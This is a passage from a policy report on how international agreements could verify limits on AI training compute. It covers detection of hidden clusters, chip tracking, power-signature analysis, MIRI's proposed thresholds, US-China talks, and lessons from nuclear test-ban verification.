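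| H100-equivalents | Compute in one year at 40% utilisation | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Nothing distinctive |

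The middle column uses the formula above, with 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip. A cluster that fits in a shipping container could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within a year.

### Following the chips

The alternative is to track chips instead of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its records to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about ten times the number in the 29-day example, so today's inventories only loosely limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Even when investigators know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is.

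New chips are much easier to follow. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips as the main method and looking for secret data centres as a supplement. Governments would first declare their existing chips. Inspectors would count them, set up cameras to make sure they stayed in place, and follow new ones from the factory.

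The first declaration is the weak point, because a government could leave some of its existing chips off the list, and inspectors at the declared sites would never see them. The 1974 protocol similarly relied on self-reported yields.

### Telling training from other work

The chips used to train a model can also run inference (answering users' questions) or scientific calculations. Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Outsiders may not know who uses even a well-studied site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a week using 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation. But it describes Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as only a "speculative" user.

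A meter on the electricity supply could help distinguish training a model from answering users' requests. In conventional training, all the chips calculate and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Calculating takes more power than exchanging results, so the site's consumption rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Users' requests arrive irregularly and do not produce this rhythm.

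In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present software that follows this rhythm even as it changes speed. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators were not hiding them, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without such a run. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. At 288 recordings a day, an honest site would still produce about three false alarms daily. Combining a day's recordings reduces that number. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run, the software still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise the researchers tried. In small-scale tests, that disguise also made training two to four times as expensive.

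These results come from simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar cycle can set off the alarm. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports an experiment on real hardware, in which researchers measured the power used by a single Nvidia H200 chip. They distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models their software had not seen. But their probe took ten million readings a second beside the chip, so inspectors would need much closer access than for a meter at the building's supply. Neither experiment tested a meter on the supply of a working data centre.

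Another option is to make large training runs impractical, so that nobody has to recognise them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a model that answers questions in text, which takes little data, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the large updates needed to train a model together. Inspectors would have to check the cables. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could set up these groups with minor changes to existing equipment, though better methods of training over slow connections would make the limit less effective.

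### Estimating how much compute a run used

From outside, analysts can estimate what chips a site has and how fast they are, but not how heavily or for how long the chips were used. When a company publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes infers its training compute from its scores on standard tests. This method is imprecise and requires a model that outsiders can test, so it cannot measure a secret run.

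With a trusted meter on site, inspectors could use the electricity consumed:

E = r × C + E₀

where *E* is the total energy, *C* the number of operations, *r* the energy per operation and *E₀* the energy used for everything else, such as cooling and idle chips. The difficulty is that *r* varies, much as the constants relating magnitude to yield varied with the rock. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, and found values from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules. Most of the spread came from the format of the numbers. Even within one 16-bit format, *r* varied by a factor of two.

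They then calculated how much undeclared work could fit within this uncertainty. With a power meter and confirmation that the declared work ran, the upper bound was 1.16 times the most work the machine could have done in that period in the declared format. The bound can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It is cautious and may be unreachable, but they constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that maximum. The strongest additional checks they considered, which included rerunning the declared work under the observed conditions, lowered the bound to 0.059.

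In 29 days at full speed, the 100,000 chips could do 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the A100 result applied to them, about 6% of that, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could remain hidden. An inspector could accept that under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but not under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the hidden amount would be about 15 times the limit.

Inspectors could also check how the chips' time was used. The operator would keep a register of what each chip did, and inspectors would check samples by rerunning the work in a data centre that both sides trusted. The operator would have to show that too little unexplained time remained for a forbidden run. The large cluster could do a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, or 1 percent of its 29 days, so for a limit at that level the operator would have to account for more than 99 percent of the cluster's time.

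Records of network traffic could provide some of the evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going into and out of a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method covers known clusters but not the search for undeclared ones.

### What is ready

Inspections could start as soon as governments allowed them, because inspectors can count chips and install cameras with existing technology. Satellite imagery and electricity records are also available now. But Scher and Thiergart judged in late 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used.

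This includes most of what chips might report about themselves. For instance, a chip could prove roughly where it was by answering signals from servers at known locations, since the delay limits how far away it can be. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that relying on a chip's own readings would require tamper-resistant hardware and trustworthy monitoring software that did not yet exist.

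*Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise concludes that determined operators could probably get around chip-based records and attached monitoring devices until research advances substantially. The paper, which draws on interviews with 18 experts, considers whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence the options most ready for use. A whistleblower can reveal a hidden cluster, its purpose and how much compute it has used, without any instrument. But nobody can calculate the chance that one will come forward, because it depends on how many people know about the cluster and how loyal they are.

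### One cluster, many runs

A seismologist who locates a nuclear test has usually found one explosion, but a computing cluster can do many training runs, one after another or at the same time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the time could complete more than 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers also use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best way to train. A cluster's total capacity therefore sets an upper limit on the size of its largest run, but the actual run may be much smaller.

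One run can also use many clusters. In newer methods of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. The sites can be far apart and use ordinary internet connections, so there may be no single large building for outsiders to find. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Rahman, about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Rahman expects much larger runs to be feasible, but is extrapolating from small experiments.

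*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, the largest runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. That would undermine satellite surveillance more than chip tracking. Distributed training is less efficient, so it needs more chips for the same result, which makes a register that covers most chips harder to evade. Rahman considers chip tracking and whistleblower programmes among the most effective countermeasures, and thinks limits on sites' internet connections would be too easy to get around.

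Developers also do more of a model's training after pre-training than they used to. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make good ones more likely. Generating the attempts can take much of the compute, and this step resembles answering users' questions. It may not show the once-a-second rhythm of conventional training, and it can run on different chips from those that adjust the model. An inspector might therefore classify much of a training run as inference.

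After training, a developer can often get better answers from a model by using more compute on each question. Rahman notes that this extra compute can substitute for extra training compute. It does not count towards the training total, so even a perfect measurement of a training run would leave out part of what makes a system capable.

### How small a cluster could outsiders find?

The best public estimate, from Koopmanschap and Barten, is that remote observation alone can detect a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 would need about ten months for 10²⁶ FLOP and three days for 10²⁴. The estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the cluster. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A cluster of 100,000 could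 perform more than 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than was used to train Grok 4. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research, so the true detection limit could be considerably lower.

Cooperation could lower it much further. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied what an authority in the United States could find with access to data from the electricity grid and customers' meters. Sixteen H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. Most businesses use much less power when they are closed. In one sample of buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1 percent had a load that steady. Parshall concludes that an authority could almost always spot a 16-chip cluster that has its own meter.

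Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites, each using an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

A cluster behind the meter of a much larger customer would not stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit. If *k* of *N* possible sites contain hidden chips, and a visit always finds them, the chance that *n* random visits find at least one is about

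1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to conceal 16 chips, and that a two-year training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 of them. Inspectors would need fewer than 3,000 visits a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those 130 sites. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only about 13 sites, so the same chance of detection would take about 24,000 visits a year. Less favourable assumptions about where the chips are hidden raise the two figures to about 6,700 and 40,000. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

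These calculations leave out clusters that generate their own power. They also assume that the grid data are genuine, which is reasonable when a government is looking for a private developer in its own country. A government hiding its own project could falsify the data or keep inspectors away, so foreign inspectors would need their own meters and a right of access. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft agreement uses the 16-chip figure, is less confident than Parshall. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that a cluster that small "probably isn't reliably monitorable," but that someone might notice it during the two years it would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

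## Have proposed AI triggers been set by what can be monitored?

The first AI triggers appeared in domestic law and required developers to report any training run above a threshold. Because governments did not need to find hidden clusters to apply these triggers, they could set the threshold as low as they liked, whatever outsiders could detect.

The European Union's AI Act says that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a California bill, SB 1047, used the same figure as its starting threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, and California's governor vetoed the bill.

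*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives practical reasons for regulators to count compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a high threshold exempts small companies and universities, which cannot afford runs that large. These reasons support using compute but don't determine whether the threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because the European total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data, which most estimates of training compute leave out. The article recommends using a threshold as a filter to pick out models for a closer look. If the filter is off by a factor of ten, regulators will examine some harmless models or miss some risky ones, but they won't ban any by mistake.

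### Lower numbers for a harder job

Most proposed treaties set their triggers at smaller training runs, even though larger runs are more visible and a treaty has to work when a government is hiding a project. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists proposals to start regulation at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest figure comes from the global compute cap, a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that would also prohibit models above 10²⁴. Another draft, by Tolga Bilge, would reserve development above 10²³ for a joint international laboratory and forbid it altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

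All of these proposals set triggers well below 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a year's computation for the smallest cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect. Even Bilge's ban starts at about a fifth of that. The proposals evidently either relied on inspectors and chip registers or were not based on what can be monitored.

Monitoring did influence the choice of what to measure. Miotti and his colleagues, and separately the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, preferred compute to the number of parameters because compute is easier to monitor. Parameters are the internal values that training adjusts, and their number tends to rise with compute.

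The review ends by proposing a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The exact threshold matters less here because crossing it would lead to an audit rather than a ban. But someone would still have to judge the danger, and according to the review, nobody yet knows how to make tests of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive.

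### How MIRI arrived at 10²⁴

MIRI has explained in unusual detail why its draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval above 10²². Post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, would have a stricter limit of 10²³. People could keep using existing models, however much compute went into them.

The ban would start a little below the compute used to train two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI did not think the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the way that concerned it, so it needed a reason to forbid training weaker ones.

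It aimed to let the world have the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. Setting a numerical limit to meet that aim would require knowing how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, and nobody knows. The usual forecasting tool is a scaling law. Developers train a series of small models, measure each one's error in predicting text it has not seen, and extend the curve to a larger run. This forecasts the larger model's prediction error, but not what the model will be able to do. The forecast also depends on training methods and data staying the same, when both are improving fast.

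OpenAI's GPT-3 family illustrates the first problem. The early models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. (Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress.) If a dangerous ability appeared as suddenly, experiments below the threshold might give little warning.

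MIRI also thought that frontier models might already be close to dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI was particularly concerned about models that can do AI research. Its agreement would restrict research as well as training, and inspectors would find the research restrictions harder to verify if such models became widespread.

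Given this uncertainty, MIRI wanted to be cautious. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The delay before any agreement takes effect is another reason for a low threshold. MIRI expected the agreement to be one or two years away, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, which is more than was used to train either of the two models MIRI named.

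The cliff argument is a good reason to set the limit below the frontier, but it does not determine how far below. Someone who accepted every step of it could just as well choose 10²³ or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI more or less admits this, calling its numbers a best guess and the ban a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins.

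MIRI lists monitoring among the secondary considerations. It says monitoring is a reason for higher thresholds, because 100,000 chips doing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips doing one of 10²⁴. But it writes, "Overall we've chosen not to prioritize this consideration very much."

MIRI had a different reason for the 10²² trigger, which it wanted high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Inspectors would check that developers of larger training runs used only algorithms from before the agreement. Nobody would check smaller runs, so MIRI is also betting that secret research will not make 10²² FLOP enough to train a superintelligence.

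### Sixteen chips

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for the same institute's book about superintelligence, uses the same numbers. Under its chip rule, any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, open to monitoring by a new international agency. Chips belong to the same group if they are in one place, work on the same task over a network, or have connections between their host machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second.

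MIRI itself doubts that anyone could reliably monitor a cluster as small as 16 H100s, and it explains the limit on other grounds. A note to the definitions says the limit is twice the one that the book describes as clearly safe, which is a judgement about danger. The text also considers whom the rule would affect, adding that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that individuals rarely own so many.

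In MIRI's draft, monitoring has much more influence on where the chips would go than on the threshold. Countries would have 120 days to move every covered cluster into declared facilities. They could not use more sites than the agency could monitor, and the agency could order them to consolidate further. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

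This helps only with declared chips. For undeclared ones, MIRI relies partly on training being slow, since 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the post-training limit is ten times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, which the same chips would reach in 73 days at full speed or about six months at 40 percent utilisation. A violator could download a capable model, train it further on a cluster too small to declare, and finish before anyone had much time to notice. MIRI's argument from the length of the run therefore offers little support for the post-training limit, which is the harder of the two to enforce.

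The treaty text also counts operations as either their 16-bit equivalent or the number actually performed, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

The limits are meant to change. The agency's director-general could change the training limits or the size at which a cluster is covered immediately, for thirty days, if delay would pose a security risk. For the change to last longer, a 15-member council would have to approve it by a majority of those voting. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. Countries with large AI industries may find that hard to accept, since other governments could outvote them and lower the limits on their companies.

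### Starting from what can be checked

No draft treaty from 2026 seems to have based its compute limit on what inspectors could verify. The closest work is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, European and Chinese authors that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. It examines how to turn the aims of AI governance into concrete claims that another country can check. To take an invented example, an inspector can't test a promise to develop AI responsibly, but could at least investigate a statement that a certain data centre carried out no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP in March.

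The paper discusses three complementary approaches, which Shih and colleagues call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It also considers how the two countries could develop the methods together so that both would trust them. Shih and colleagues caution that some methods are much more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. Their paper is meant to prepare for a dialogue and is far from a treaty text.

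The proposals therefore have three different starting points:

| Starting point | Examples | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated danger | MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP; the global compute cap | A cautious guess at how much compute a dangerous model needs |
| What can be verified | The approach of Shih and colleagues | The claims that the other side can check |
| Administrative convenience | The EU's 10²⁵; the 10²⁶ in Biden's order | A level that picks out large developers and spares small ones |

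These categories overlap. The European and American numbers also rest on the idea that larger models are riskier, and MIRI thought about hobbyists.

A compute limit based on danger has to keep falling as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability drops threefold a year, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² FLOP, the level of MIRI's trigger, in a little over four years to keep forbidding the same ability. MIRI proposes restricting research so that methods stop improving, but research is harder to monitor than a data centre. MIRI also acknowledges that too low a threshold would "leave a huge amount of value on the table", and its draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

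Setting the limit by what can be verified would make it easier to agree on whether someone had broken it, but the limit could end up too high to prevent harm. If verification relied on satellites alone, the treaty would permit training runs up to about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban. Inspectors could support a lower limit, but only once governments had admitted them. If negotiators waited for better methods, developers could train whatever they liked in the meantime.

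Convenient numbers go out of date. The 100,000-chip cluster in the previous section could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, so a figure meant to single out exceptional models may come to cover many ordinary ones. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem by making models below the threshold more capable. The AI Act, Biden's order and the California bill all let officials revise the number, and Heim and Koessler think revisions might be needed as often as every couple of months. Even frequent revision doesn't help when a developer fails to report. A government can investigate a company on its own territory, but it has no such power over another government.

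### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not agreed on a training threshold, and public accounts of their talks mention none. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a more modest measure to Chinese officials in Manhattan, a system of alerts for AI incidents. American restrictions on chip exports were not discussed, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

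On 26 September, after a summit in Washington, the US and China announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The channel needs its own trigger, an incident serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Under Bessent's idea, each side would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. Like the domestic rules, this depends on self-reporting.

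President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they both thought "minimum guardrails" were a good idea but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation that held superintelligence back. A cap on training compute at any level would be hard to reconcile with that.

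The next day, Bessent reported a more specific commitment, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). It is hard to see how either country could check this from outside. The two leaders evidently did not require the promise to be verifiable, though they also gave up little by making it, since neither country has said it wants to hand such decisions to machines.

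Neither government appears to have published an outcome of the November dialogue by early December. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggested that the two countries next discuss the steps a developer must take before releasing a system. A release is much easier to observe than a training run, because the developer makes the system available to others. But a trigger at release would miss any model that a company or an army kept for its own use, and MIRI would object that a dangerous model already exists by the time it is released.

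Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States is already limiting China's compute without an agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. If a treaty later required each country to declare its chips, a government that had obtained some despite these controls would have a reason not to declare them.

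## Which lessons carry over to AI training, and which do not?

Test-ban monitors could rely on a signal they could detect without the testing government's cooperation. If an AI cluster is too small to spot from a satellite, outsiders depend on what the host government declares and which inspectors it admits.

### Undeclared sites, shared buildings and copied models

Inspections that rely on countries to declare their facilities can miss secret ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them. No state is known to have diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the agency's standard agreements. But those agreements were built around declared facilities, and the agency missed secret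 ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Part of Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to declared facilities.

After the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991, dozens of states accepted a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to many more locations. Baker found no major failure under it, but almost no state has tested it. For 2021, the agency was still working out whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared nuclear activities. Hidden chips would probably be harder to rule out, since a cluster big enough to matter can fit in a shipping container.

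A declared nuclear test site has one main purpose, so the 1976 treaty could count any nuclear explosion inside one as a weapons test. But a data centre may be used to train a model, answer customers' questions and do work for the army in the same week. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma states face in trying to curb military uses of a technology without limiting valuable civilian ones. Daley draws on their comparison of missile silos, which are easy to recognise from above, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI clusters somewhere in between. They are large industrial installations, but their appearance doesn't reveal what they are computing.

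An illegal training run also leaves the violator with a finished model, whereas an illegal nuclear test only provides better data for a weapon that still has to be built and deployed. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The internal values of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it.

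Monitors therefore have less time. Daley writes that a system which detects a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning." The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so an inspector who came once a month might arrive after someone had copied the model.

Repetition gives less protection, too. If monitors have a 20 percent chance of catching each illegal nuclear test, they have an 89 percent chance of catching at least one in a series of ten. A single training run may be all a violator needs. (The comparison is a little unfair to monitors, because a secret AI project would also need experiments and staff, and a run that lasts months gives an informant time to come forward.)

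### Monitoring without giving away secrets

If outsiders need access, the inspected country has to worry about what else they will learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyse this as a game between two states. One promises not to arm, and the other rewards it for keeping the promise. In each period, a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, monitors notice it with probability τ. Leaving out the cost of the effort, the first state has no reason to cheat if

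λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ λ × G/S

The left side is the chance that the cheating comes to light. It includes the first λ because the model assumes that everyone learns of a successful cheater's new weapon at once. *S* is the value the deal creates for the two states together, and *G* is how much better off a successful cheater is than one who gets caught. If *G* is five times *S* and a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success, monitors need at least a 44 percent chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 15 percent, they need 71 percent. An AI developer might keep a successful AI model secret. The first λ would then drop out, and the two figures would rise to about 56 and 88 percent.

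This sets a minimum for monitoring. There is also a maximum, because inspections may reveal where a country is weak, and beyond some point the other side would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the great powers limited large warships between the world wars but not aircraft. Spies could see a battleship under construction, but checking aircraft factories required inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were.

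The two sides can sometimes redesign the monitoring. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there.

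Daley wants the same separation for AI, which he calls "filterability". Inspectors should learn whether a country has complied and little else, and the country should be able to check what they collected. This is harder than inspecting missiles because a series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and learn more from them years later with better AI. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that anyone could do the same for frontier training against a hostile state.

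### How much monitoring is enough?

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) argues that judging whether the other side is cooperating is a political problem in its own right. In her account, governments agree on verification when the main players want the treaty and think workable monitoring will not burden them too much. Players who don't want the treaty make the real difficulties worse. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found no general answer to how much verification is enough, because negotiators have to settle it in each agreement.

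Coe and Vaynman disagree with scholars who treat domestic politics as the main obstacle to a treaty. They argue that hawks can block one only because the inspections that would satisfy them would expose too many of the other side's secrets. The history of test bans supports both views, in different years. In 1963 Khrushchev really feared spies among the inspectors. But in 1974 American officials preferred a cap far higher than the lowest one they believed they could verify from outside the Soviet Union. Van der Vink and Paine argue that later opponents of a ban presented ordinary uncertainty in monitoring as a fatal flaw.

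Daley expects these problems to make one another worse in AI. A government that fears spying will restrict what monitors see, which leaves the monitors less certain. Opponents of the agreement at home then cite the uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI helps monitors detect violations but also helps them infer secrets, so better monitoring could make agreement harder.

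Each step has happened in arms control, but nobody has yet seen the whole loop in AI, and the missile treaty shows that negotiators can break it. Baker is more hopeful for that reason. He argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators have managed. For example, inspectors have counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design, and nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities.

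Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand. The strongest nuclear systems all followed weaker ones. The IAEA, for example, began with research reactors. His plan depends on chips with built-in monitoring that is secure and protects secrets, and most of that technology is not ready. Expansion could also come too late. States strengthened the IAEA's powers only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. Other countries stopped Iraq in time, but they may not be able to contain a dangerous AI model once someone has copied it.

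Daley points out that Cold War agreements often rested on both sides accepting rough parity, another condition that may be missing for AI. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival any warning.

### Begin inspections below the limit

The 1990 protocol set the threshold for on-site measurement at 50 kilotons, a third of the treaty's limit. A country planning a test above the limit could avoid on-site measurement only by claiming less than a third of the true yield, and distant seismographs would almost certainly expose a lie that large.

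The gap needed between the trigger and the limit depends on the measurement error. Suppose 95 percent of estimates are within a factor *K* of the true value. If an activity right at the limit is to have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being estimated below the trigger, the trigger must be lower than the limit by a factor of about *K*^1.58. With *K* = 2, that is a factor of three, the ratio of 150 to 50. If estimates of training compute could be wrong by a factor of ten, the gap would have to be nearly fortyfold. MIRI proposes a hundredfold gap, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It chose those numbers for other reasons, but they leave a reasonable margin, enough for errors of up to a factor of about 18.

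The lesson applies only if someone has an independent estimate to compare with the declaration. Inspectors could make one at a declared data centre by counting chips and metering power. They have no estimate for a cluster they don't know about, and lowering the trigger will not help them find it.

A low trigger also covers a very large number of lawful runs. The United States and the Soviet Union together carried out about 500 underground explosions in the first 14 years of the cap, but a 100,000-chip cluster could complete a 10²² FLOP run in about four minutes. Inspectors would have to rely on automatic records for most of these runs, which makes the secrecy problem worse.

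### Agree on errors and accidents in advance

The 1974 understanding on slight, accidental breaches did not settle how much evidence would justify an accusation. Ifft recalls that the White House had been warned about the uncertainty in yield estimates but was unprepared for the controversy when charges of Soviet cheating leaked to conservative newspaper columnists. American and British seismologists also disagreed for years about how to estimate yields, until the Americans accepted that the lower British estimates were more accurate.

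An AI agreement could set such rules before anyone is suspected of a violation. Suppose estimates at declared sites are within a factor of 1.5 of the truth 95 percent of the time. A developer who trains exactly at the limit would have an even chance of appearing to exceed it. If a formal accusation required an estimate at least 1.5 times the limit, the chance of falsely accusing that developer would be one in 40. Estimates above the limit but below 1.5 times the limit could lead to consultations or an extra inspection.

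AI developers can avoid accidental breaches more easily than bomb designers, who could not predict a yield exactly or stop an explosion halfway. Developers can estimate a run's compute beforehand and track the total as it grows. Stopping a 29-day run a day late adds only about 3.5 percent to its compute. Honest mistakes are more likely to come from the counting rules, such as those on whether to include compute used to produce synthetic training data.

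The best argument against any tolerance is that developers will plan to use it. After the cap took effect, American officials approved tests designed for the full 150 kilotons. That did little damage, because a bomb of 160 kilotons is not much more dangerous than one of 150. A training run 5 percent over the limit will probably also produce a model similar to one trained at the limit, but if the model turns out to be dangerous, consultations afterwards won't remove the copies. Developers should therefore have to report before they reach the limit, while stopping would still help.

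### Calibrate the instruments together

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over Soviet yields for years before they exchanged the calibration data they had agreed to share in 1974. Two governments considering a compute limit could avoid some of this argument by both measuring the same training job, one whose compute is already known. They could then publish the errors in their measurements.

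These tests could begin without a treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which tested seismic monitoring for two decades before governments adopted a complete ban. He thinks AI testing should be much faster and could start with unofficial or separate national exercises. He suggests that the testers agree beforehand on which forms of cheating to simulate, disclose who is paying them and have others repeat the work, to make it harder for either side to manufacture doubts later. Shih and colleagues also call for joint research that both countries can trust.

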